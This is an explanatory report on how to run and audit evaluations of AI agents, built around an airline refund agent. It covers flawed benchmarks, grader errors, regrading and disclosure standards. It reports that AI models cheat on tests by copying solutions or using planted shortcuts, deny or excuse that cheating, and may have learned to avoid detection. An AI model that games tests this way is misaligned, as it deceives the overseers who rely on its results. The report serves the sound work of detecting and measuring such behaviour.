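| Use only methods that the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
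| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of five, which suggests about 20 runs per wording. With so few runs, all of these differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that a polite request solves the problem.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven models on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, with and without a rule about what counted as a valid result. With the rule, GPT-5.4's cheating rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. The other six models' rates changed by less than ten points, and two of them rose slightly. All these rates would be lower without planted shortcuts, but the comparison is still useful. A clear rule makes the verdict fair, so the airline should give every agent one with the same wording, but it shouldn't expect agents to obey it.

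### Cheating that nobody finds

Every cheating rate here depends on how much cheating was detected. AISI tested its scanner on examples that people had already found, which gives some idea of how much the scanner misses. But those examples leave out cheating too subtle for people to notice, so the real miss rate is probably higher. AISI calls its rates lower bounds for this reason. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results about what models can do, and knows of no successful cheating in its published results.

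Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't help much. In AISI's tests, models did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Many of the models told AISI that what they had done was allowed. A scanner built on the same model might well accept the same excuse, just as some graders favour their own outputs. *BAITBENCH* used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges, and also tested GPT-5.4 and a Claude Opus model as agents. It checked its judges separately, and both of those agents still had high cheating rates, so the overlap can't have hidden all the cheating. The airline can reduce the risk by using a scanner from a different model family and by having code list every file and web address the agent opened.

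Comparing the results of two different methods also gives a rough estimate of how many cheating runs both missed. Suppose the scanner finds 16 cheating runs, the code finds 10, and 8 are found by both. The scanner found 8 of the code's 10, so it seems to catch about 80% of cheating runs, which implies a total of 16 / 0.80 = 20. Together they found 16 + 10 − 8 = 18, so about two are missing. This works only if the methods make unrelated mistakes. If both miss the same kind of cheating, the true number is higher than the estimate.

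A low cheating rate is harder to interpret than a high one. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a test with 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

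The simplest explanation is that the newer models behave better. But METR warned in its report on Sol that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, they might have learned to avoid detection. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. A scanner's results can't distinguish between the two explanations, since both would lead to fewer flags.

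Some tests can detect cheating without anyone recognising it in a transcript. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that were impossible to pass honestly, so any pass had to be cheating (see *Background*). Some leading models cheated in most cases. The airline could write a task in which a refund requires a code that neither the customer nor any of the agent's tools can supply. An honest agent would say that it can't continue, and one that enters the right code must have got it from somewhere it shouldn't have looked. Given AISI's experience, the airline should run such a task only in a sealed test environment.

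## Auditing the tests and the graders

An airline that deliberately includes one impossible task to catch cheating may have made several others impossible by mistake. Its test may also include tasks that any agent passes, or graders that reject good work. An audit looks for these faults. Programs can do the early checks with little effort, before anyone has to read a run.

### Five checks, in order

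1. Run a reference solution, which must pass.
2. Run an agent that does nothing, which must fail.
3. Investigate every task that no agent solves.
4. Regrade stored runs and compare the new verdicts with the old ones.
5. Have people read the runs whose verdicts are in dispute.

Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, comes with software that can run the reference solutions as if they were an agent. Harbor's *Running Terminal-Bench* tells users to do this first to confirm that the installation works. No AI model takes part, so a failure must come from the task, the grader or the set-up. The airline should repeat this check before each round of testing, because tasks can break over time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of agents that operate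 a desktop computer. This lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

A reference solution that passes proves only that the grader accepts that one answer. Anthropic's guide mentions several METR tasks that asked the agent to reach a stated score, although the grader required a higher one. Models such as Claude lost points for following the instruction, while models that ignored it did better. A reference solution that comfortably beat the stated score would have passed without revealing the fault. The airline can add a second reference run that only just qualifies, such as a cancellation 23 hours and 50 minutes after booking.

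The do-nothing agent checks for the opposite fault, a test that might pass every agent. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for people who write Terminal-Bench tasks, requires this check. On the airline half of τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, the customer wants something the policy forbids, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The airline can't drop these tasks, because they catch an agent that refunds everybody, but it can require the agent to read the booking and tell the customer why it is refusing. It can also publish the do-nothing score next to the others, because a score of 45% is much less impressive when empty responses get 38%.

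An audit can also use wrong answers that are less obvious than an empty reply. *Veritas* (2026) used a model to read the grading code of 82 tasks in a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam and write answers meant to expose faults. A second model tried to refute each suspected fault, and the researchers ran the answers through the graders. In 27 of the tasks, the grader accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. One genetics grader took no points off for listing genes that didn't belong. For the airline, useful wrong answers would include a refund of $204 instead of $240, a refund to the wrong card, and a correct refund plus a cancellation nobody asked for.

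Anthropic's guide recommends suspecting the task before the agents when no agent ever passes it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 coding tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But *ProbeAgent* (2026) reran the reference solutions for nine tasks that every agent had failed, and all nine passed. This shows that the nine tasks can be solved, but their instructions may still be unfair, because the coding tasks OpenAI found flawed also have working reference solutions. Someone still has to read the instruction alongside a few failed runs and judge whether a competent person could have known what the grader required. Teams that build a hard test by keeping the tasks with the lowest pass rates need this step most, because that rule favours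 broken tasks, as Terminal-Bench's *Harbor Index* points out.

Regrading stored runs shows whether a real fault changed any verdicts. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) confirmed several defects in the tools that benchmarks give to agents, but found that in some cases they had changed no verdicts. In one case, the agent and the reference solution had used the same faulty tool, so the fault did not affect the comparison between them.

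People have less to read if they focus on the runs where two graders disagree. *VeriCUA* (2026) used a model grader to check the official verdicts on 814 recorded runs, and the model grader disagreed with 81 of them. On the 57 disputed runs from OSWorld, a separate adjudicator that saw neither verdict disagreed with the official grader 37 times. The airline's clerks can also settle such disputes without seeing either verdict.

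### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each task, and stopped using it in February 2026 for two reasons. The review of the 138 tasks found about 82 faulty ones, or 16% of the full set of 500. Every leading model OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory, so a higher score might only mean that a model had seen more of the answers in training. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public.

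Over eight months, the pass rate of leading models on those 731 tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the tasks. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

In one review, agents built on OpenAI's Codex software opened each project's code, ran the tests and investigated why models had failed. They did this several times per task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before reading the filter's analysis, and they escalated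 disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds, each of which could easily turn up in the airline's tests:

| Fault | In a coding task | In an airline task |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand a detail, such as a function name, that the instructions never mention | The grader fails an agent that finds the booking by flight number instead of by name |
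| Underspecified instructions | Hidden tests check a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | The grader expects a $50 voucher that the policy doesn't mention |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests skip part of the feature, so incomplete work passes | The grader checks the refund but not the cancellation |
| Misleading instructions | The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | The customer's script says economy, but the database says basic economy |

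Low-coverage tests produce false passes, while the other faults mostly produce false fails. The same benchmark can have both problems, as METR's maintainers showed when they rejected much of the code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

The engineers and the agents broadly agreed about what was wrong, and their fault categories overlapped in 74% of cases. But the engineers more often chose several faults for the same task, and they were much more likely to find low-coverage tests. They named these as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30) in the agent review. OpenAI concludes that its agents found the same broad problems but labelled them conservatively.

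The agents' access to the code may explain part of the difference. An instruction that looks incomplete on its own can become clear from how the rest of the project works, and OpenAI gave the agents access partly so they could recognise such cases. Low-coverage tests are also harder to find by examining failed attempts, because incomplete work can pass them.

Neither 200 nor 249 is the true number of broken tasks. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, and "not broken" was never the most common label for a task. If OpenAI had included some unflagged tasks, it could have measured how often engineers call a sound task broken. The reviews also left out the other 445 tasks, where the filter may have missed faults. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks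 at 15% to 24%. That is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

These faults can't be treated as a fixed deduction from every agent's score, because the best model must have passed some of the broken tasks. Its pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so it passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200, it passed at least 56. It may have submitted incomplete work that the tests accepted, guessed an unstated requirement or already known the solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Broken tasks can therefore favour an agent that copies solutions over one that works them out.

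OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it. Developers wrote the benchmark's tests to check one particular change to a project, and such tests often reject other changes that would work just as well. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### How many fail verdicts are wrong

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five public benchmarks had marked as failures. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each labelled every run from its full record, including screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure. Neither group saw the models' labels or the other group's.

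The audit found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts were wrong. In 16 runs the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it, and in seven the task was broken. Another five runs didn't contain enough evidence to decide whether the verdict was right.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Failed runs audited | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Text, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 |
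| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | Match with a reference answer from the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| WorkArena | Fields in business records | 24 | 0 | 0 |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations but was still marked as failing. An AssistantBench agent looking for a restaurant ran into a search-engine error and then an anti-bot test. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena's method is the closest to the airline's database check, so finding no errors in its 24 runs is encouraging, but a sample that small leaves an error rate of up to about 12% plausible.

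The overall figure is uncertain too. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and that doesn't account for differences in judgement between labellers. On the 104 shared runs, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on which model or group of people did the labelling. The labels also depended on what was recorded of each run. Without screenshots, the two models found 8 and 6 grader errors instead of 14 and 10. The airline's auditors will need to see the database before and after each run as well as the conversation.

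If an agent scores 40% on 100 tasks and these error rates apply to its 60 failures, the grader rejected about 6.4 good runs and about 2.8 tasks were broken. Counting the good runs as passes and removing the broken tasks gives a corrected score of 46.4 / 97.2, or about 48%. But Dong and colleagues didn't audit any passes, so their rates can only raise a score.

Faulty graders matter more as agents improve. If a grader rejects every correct answer on eight of 100 tasks, an agent that passes 40 tasks has 60 failures, of which at most about 13% are caused by the grader. An agent that passes 84 has only 16 failures, and up to half could be caused by the grader.

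This happened with CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The best agents scored about 20% when its developers built it, and few runs came close enough to a right answer to expose the grader's mistakes. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explained how Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Changing the scaffold to Claude Code raised the score to 78%. Fixing the grading and removing one task added the other 17 points.

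The developers had run each task three times by hand and accepted any answer within the range those results suggested. When all three results were identical, the range was a single value, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. The instructions for other tasks had more than one valid reading. The developers checked Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and marked them all correct. They removed the other task because its dataset was no longer online.

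About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from the scaffold. But Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with the old scaffold than with Claude Code. The post describes regrading by hand only for Opus 4.5's answers. Other agents may have lost points for the same valid answers, so the 95% isn't directly comparable with older scores.

### Conversations that nobody graded

A grader that never runs can also hurt an agent's results. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards using only their published records. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds. HAL's makers wrote one scaffold for this benchmark and intended the other, Generalist, for any kind of task. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing the database, Generalist trailed by 13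 percentage points. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are much less accurate.

τ-bench grades a conversation only when it formally ends. That happens when the agent transfers the customer to a person, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist sent a single closing message and exited. Unless it had already transferred the customer, the grader ran only if the simulated customer answered that message with the stop signal, which it usually didn't do. The benchmark graded only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other scaffold, and HAL stored the rest as failures. Liu replayed the agent's recorded actions and applied τ-bench's own rule to the ungraded conversations. Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap between the scaffolds closed.

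Most of that gain came from tasks where the correct run only reads the database. τ-bench passes any run on those tasks that leaves the database unchanged, so the regraded score can still count a run that did nothing as a success. On tasks that require a change, the success rate rose by less, from 28% to 33%. The 23 ungraded runs that passed those tasks all made the required change.

The airline can prevent this mistake by recording "not graded" separately from "failed" and reporting the share of runs that reached the grader. A score reported as "30%, with 51% graded" would have shown readers that almost half the runs were never graded.

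Liu also found the grader's actions in 68% of HAL's 2,334 airline records. τ-bench runs the reference solution to work out the correct final database, and it had added those steps to the list of the agent's actions. In 58 records, the list showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent had used no tools. Someone reading such a record would credit the agent with the grader's work, so the software should label every action with who took it. HAL's cost figures were also exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs.

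HAL's maintainers reproduced all three faults within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but the archived numbers remain as they were.

### Repairing a test without favouring one agent

Suppose two versions of the airline's agent score 70 and 72 on 100 tasks. The team investigates the failures of the first version, which it hopes to release, and finds that the grader wrongly failed six of its runs. It fixes the grader, regrades only the first version, and reports scores of 76 and 72. But the same fault had wrongly failed eight of the second version's runs, so the correct scores are 76 and 80. The team therefore chooses the worse version, even though every correction it made was right.

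The airline can avoid this by having someone choose the repair based on the task and the policy, without knowing which agent it helps. If the fault is in the grader or the answer key, the team can then regrade every agent's stored runs, including the passes, as it would after changing a criterion. If the fault is in the instructions or the simulated booking system, the team has to run every agent again on that task, because agents might have acted differently with the correct version.

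Regrading can introduce mistakes. τ²-bench includes a command for scoring old runs with a new grader. Liu found that the command misread four files of telephone-support runs and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 percentage points, and the program reported no error. Teams can check for this by first regrading the old runs with the old grader. If the scores don't match the originals, the replay is faulty and the team shouldn't trust it with the new grader.

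A correct repair can change the ranking. When τ²-bench improved its grading of banking tasks, one model moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some from fail to pass and others from pass to fail, and reversed the order of two models. The airline should therefore publish the old and new verdicts for each task, so that anyone who disagrees with one repair can undo it and recalculate the scores. τ²-bench published both the old and new scores for its banking tasks, and a later release keeps old and new results on separate pages.

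METR handled a larger revision in a similar way in January 2026. It removed 15 of its time-horizon tasks and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. It also added 73 tasks. METR published the old and new estimates side by side, and its results page still offers both. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while that of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, so no single conversion factor could have turned the old estimates into the new ones.

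METR was also moving to different testing software, so it ran the old tasks on both the old and new software to separate the effect of the software from that of the task changes. It found that the software accounted for a fairly small part of the change in results. The airline should do the same if it replaces its simulated customer while repairing tasks.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The airline will have the same problem when a supplier retires the model behind an old version of the airline's agent. That version's score on the old test is still valid, so the airline can compare the two versions by running the current agent on the old test.

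## Keeping records that others can check

The airline can rerun an old test only if somebody recorded exactly what the test was. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, ran into this problem when deciding which of two SWE-bench Verified scores to cite. The scores were about ten points apart for what was nominally the same model. After an afternoon of reading, they knew that the two reports had used different scaffolds. But they still weren't sure which score to use, partly because the official scaffold's version label had since moved and they couldn't easily tell which version had produced the score.

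A mixed evaluation needs a longer record than a purely automated one because the score also depends on who graded the runs, how they were trained, and how they settled disagreements.

### A record for the refund agent

Suppose the airline has to report the evaluation in which clerks and a model grader both scored 200 runs and the model alone scored 2,000 more. With some invented details, the record could look like this:

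| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may pay refunds without a clerk's approval. The estimated success rate must reach 75%. The airline set this rule on 2 November 2026, before the first graded run. |
| Tasks | Refund set 3: 2,200 tasks drawn at random from last year's requests, one run each |
| Agent | Refund agent 4.2, on the supplier's model of 6 October; scaffold 4.2.1; limit of 40 steps; runs on 5 to 7 November; fingerprints of the instructions and the simulated booking system on file |
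| Automated graders | Code grader 12 compares the databases. The model grader (prompt 8, tuned on 100 other runs) reads that comparison and the transcript, then gives a verdict. |
| Human graders | Three refunds clerks employed by the airline. They practised on 20 other runs and did not see the model's verdicts. |
| Raw verdicts | Two clerks each graded 200 random runs and agreed on 176. The third clerk settled the other 24. The file keeps every original verdict. |
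| Model against clerks | Both pass 136, only the model passes 24, only the clerks pass 4, both fail 36 |
| Failures | Of the clerks' 60 fails, 27 lacked consent, 19 misstated the refund, 9 paid the wrong amount and 5 had other faults |
| Exclusions and cheating | Another 12 runs crashed before grading and do not count. A scanner flagged 31 runs for cheating; clerks read them all and confirmed none. |
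| Changes after results | "About a week, not counting weekends" now counts as correct timing. The policy owner decided this on 12 November, after seeing the scores. Under the old wording, the estimate was 68%. |
| Result | The model passed 1,600 of the 2,000 runs that only it graded. Corrected estimate 70%, 95% interval 65% to 75%. Below the pass mark. |
| Cost | 172 hours of clerks' time and $1,000 in model charges |

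An outsider can recompute the result from these entries by subtracting the model's ten-point excess from its 80% pass rate. The airline regraded every run after a late change to the timing rule, and the outsider can also see that this change added two points and did not affect the decision.

The wording of the pass mark matters because the top of the interval just reaches 75%. If the airline had written only "75% success", a manager could argue that the agent had not clearly failed.

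The raw verdicts show that the two clerks disagreed on 12% of runs, which the settled verdicts alone would hide.

A *fingerprint*, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone changes the file. Version labels are less dependable because a developer can later attach the same label to different software. The run dates also help identify what was tested, since suppliers sometimes replace the model behind a name without telling anyone.

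### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi published their audit in May 2026. It covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, such as SWE-bench and WebArena, and four that introduced older sets of fixed problems, such as the multiple-choice test MMLU. An auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on five fields, using the paper and its public code. These are the average scores:

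| Field | What a reader should be able to find | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, choice of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule, software environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Amount of text processed, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
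| Failure breakdown | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the agents or a fingerprint of the software environment. Without the cost, a reader can't tell whether a score came from one attempt or from the best of a thousand.

The harness field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, raises the agent papers' mean by Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, though they suggest it lowers it. The agent papers average 0.44 on that field, and without it their mean would fall to 0.36. The gap between the agent papers and the static benchmark papers comes from the identity, cost and failure fields.

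A single auditor scored everything in one pass, and some of the scores are inconsistent. MBPP, a set of programming problems, got full marks on cost for reporting the computing power used in training, but SWE-bench got zero even though it also reported the computing power used to train a model. If MBPP had got zero too, the static mean would be 0.59. AgentBench got full marks for its inference settings without naming the software that ran its openly available models, while SWE-bench lost half a mark for the same omission. Correcting such cases wouldn't close the gap, but I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the audit a pilot and want a larger one with a second auditor.

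The scores measure disclosure, so a careful experiment can score badly if its developers wrote little down. Because the audit found omissions but no false statements, Moghadasi and Ghaderi want evaluation software to write the record automatically, and they supply additions of about 30 lines each for two open-source tools. The airline could record its version numbers, dates and model charges this way, but someone would still have to enter the reason a clerk changed a verdict.

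### What the US standards institute asks for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of voluntary practices for technical staff who evaluate language models and agents. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The third part includes reporting uncertainty, giving results for individual tasks as well as totals, and limiting claims to what the evidence supports. The draft treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

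Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. In November, it opened a draft on a different kind of evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with AI than without it, so the people in them use the AI rather than grade it.

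NIST limited AI 800-2 to automated benchmarks and acknowledges that these can't meet every objective. The airline can use the draft for the automated part of its record, but it will need other guidance on choosing and training clerks, measuring their agreement and resolving their disagreements.

Two later documents fill part of this gap. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published guidance in July 2026 that builds on the NIST draft. The network's *Best Practice* recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also tells evaluators who refine their method during an evaluation to document what they changed, why, and how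 the results changed. But the network excluded agent evaluations because they raise extra problems, such as scaffold design.

The other document is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a government department. Its list of things to disclose includes the model grader's version and prompt, the rubric that human graders received, and how far people checked the automated scores. ISED also wants evaluators to declare conflicts of interest, which the airline's record does briefly by stating that the clerks work for the airline.

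### The Princeton researchers' objection

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group behind *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argues that the draft concentrates on what an agent can do and gives too little attention to whether it does so dependably. The comment asks NIST to adopt four standard objectives: consistency, safety, *robustness* (whether the agent copes with reworded requests, changed data formats and software faults) and *predictability* (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail).

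The practical disagreement is about repeated runs. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who use five runs per task, want repetition to be a basic requirement. They also want reports to give the variation on each task, so readers can tell an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Developers can work around consistent failures, for example by sending those requests to a person.

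The comment also contains a warning that a faulty answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it is confident and right. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. An airline that wants to use its agent's stated confidence to decide which refunds need a clerk should therefore fix its answer keys before measuring that confidence.

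The researchers are promoting their own framework, and the comment is based on 14 models from 2024 and 2025, but the argument for repeated runs doesn't depend on those models. The airline's record fails the Princeton test because nobody can calculate pass^k from one run per task. The airline could fix this by repeating 100 randomly chosen tasks four times each.

### Accuracy on this test and on tasks like it

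A reader of the record also needs to know which quantity the margin of error refers to. NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report from February 2026, distinguishes two that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a system does on the items in a test, while *generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on the wider population of similar items.

Suppose the refund agent attempts 100 tasks four times each. It always succeeds on half of them and succeeds half the time on the others, so its success rate is 75%. The results vary for two reasons:

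- Luck within a task. The variance is 0 on the easy tasks and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the others, or 0.125 on average.
- Differences between tasks. Each task's success rate is 0.25 away from the average, so the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625.

For benchmark accuracy, only luck matters, because the tasks are fixed:

standard error = √(0.125 / 400) = 0.018, or 1.8 points

For generalized accuracy, the airline might also have drawn an unusually easy or hard set of tasks:

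standard error = √((0.0625 + 0.125 / 4) / 100) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

Repeating the same 100 tasks indefinitely would shrink the benchmark error toward zero, but the generalized error would never fall below 2.5 points. Running 400 different tasks once each would bring the generalized error to 2.2 points for the same number of runs. New tasks are therefore more useful for predicting the overall success rate, but measuring consistency requires repeated runs.

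NIST's *New Report* points out that two agents can therefore differ clearly on a test without good evidence that they differ on similar tasks. An engineer can use benchmark accuracy to check whether an update broke anything on the existing tests, but a manager needs generalized accuracy to predict how the agent will handle next month's customers. Generalized accuracy assumes that the test tasks resemble a random sample of those customers' requests. A test set built from past failures does not resemble one, and a wider interval won't correct for that.

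NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which use all the results together to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. On data from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method could give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but it required more assumptions. It also revealed differences that don't show up in an average. One group of AI models averaged about 83% on both word problems about small tables and logic problems, but on the table problems their results varied less when the same question was repeated and more from one question to another.

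### The STREAM reporting standard

Evaluators can keep good records without outsiders ever seeing the useful parts. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what AI companies should publish about benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, how the evaluator got the model to do its best, the model's performance, the comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

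Several criteria in STREAM's checklist apply directly to the airline. If people graded the test, the report should describe who they were, how they graded and how well they agreed. If a model graded it, the report should identify the model, describe the process and state whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of people or other model graders. The checklist presents these as alternatives, but a mixed evaluation needs to report both, along with how the evaluator combined the verdicts and chose which runs people would read.

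McCaslin and colleagues also ask what result would change the conclusion. In one of their examples, a company registers in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, while a higher score would call for further testing. They also want the report to mention how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release, and any notable disagreements about what the results mean. The airline could add both to its record with almost no effort. If the refunds desk thought the agent wasn't ready and the product team disagreed, whoever makes the decision should know.

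All this information has to be in the report itself, because details scattered over other papers are easy to miss. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report can meet the standard even if the evaluation it describes is badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to find the flaws.

### What openness costs

The case for publishing everything about an evaluation is strong. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a November 2026 guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues argue that private methods, code and data make evaluations harder for others to examine or build on. With shared tasks, environments and tools, developers can focus on expert knowledge and validation instead of starting from scratch. Sharing results also saves money. EvalEval, a project that converts results into a common format,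 has collected about 229,000 of them from 31 reporting formats and estimates that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The most obvious drawback of publishing tasks is that they can end up in the training data of later models. ISED recommends withholding some tasks and comparing scores on the published and withheld sets. Suppose the airline publishes a random 200 of its 2,200 tasks, and a later agent passes 84% of those and 75% of the rest. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, so a nine-point gap is unlikely to be chance, and the agent has probably benefited from exposure to the published tasks. The comparison works only if the 200 are chosen at random, because if the airline published its clearest examples, they may be easier than the rest.

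Developers can generate training material that imitates published tasks, so ISED argues that evaluators must withhold a large proportion of their tasks to reduce this risk substantially. Transcripts of the withheld tasks need the same protection, because a transcript of a successful run contains both the task and its solution. The airline should also check its contract with the model's supplier, whose servers receive the text of every private task during testing. It can retire some private tasks each year and publish them with their transcripts, so that outsiders can check old results without spoiling the current test.

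Another way to protect tasks is to have a neutral body hold them. NIST launched such a programme in summer 2026, which tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that participation is voluntary and that NIST warned against reading too much into early results. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the programme starts with image analysis, so it won't help the airline yet.

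Replacing the clerks' names with letters does little to protect their privacy when there are only three of them and the record describes one as the group-bookings specialist with 12 years' experience. Colleagues could work out who made which mistakes, and a manager could use the disagreement figures in a performance review. Clerks who expect this have a reason to copy each other's verdicts, which would make the disagreement figures unreliable. The airline can publish the group's qualifications and overall agreement, give individual verdicts only to an auditor, and promise the clerks beforehand that it won't use the verdicts to assess staff.

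Some trade secrets are legitimate, though companies can also use them as an excuse to withhold records. If the airline reveals that a clerk checks only refunds above $500, fraudsters will request slightly less. The airline can keep the agent's instructions secret and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of them. An auditor who later receives the instructions can calculate their fingerprint and confirm that they match the version the airline tested, so the airline can't substitute different instructions unnoticed. The public still can't repeat the test without the instructions.

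ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the developers of the system. The airline could divide its material like this:

| Material | Public | Outside auditor | Agent's developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and transcripts | The 200 published tasks | All 2,200 | The 200, plus a description of the faults found in the others |
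| Clerks' verdicts | Totals and overall agreement | Every verdict, with a code for each clerk | Settled verdicts on the 200 |
| Agent's instructions | Fingerprint | Full text | Full text |
| Refund limits | That limits exist | Exact amounts | Exact amounts |

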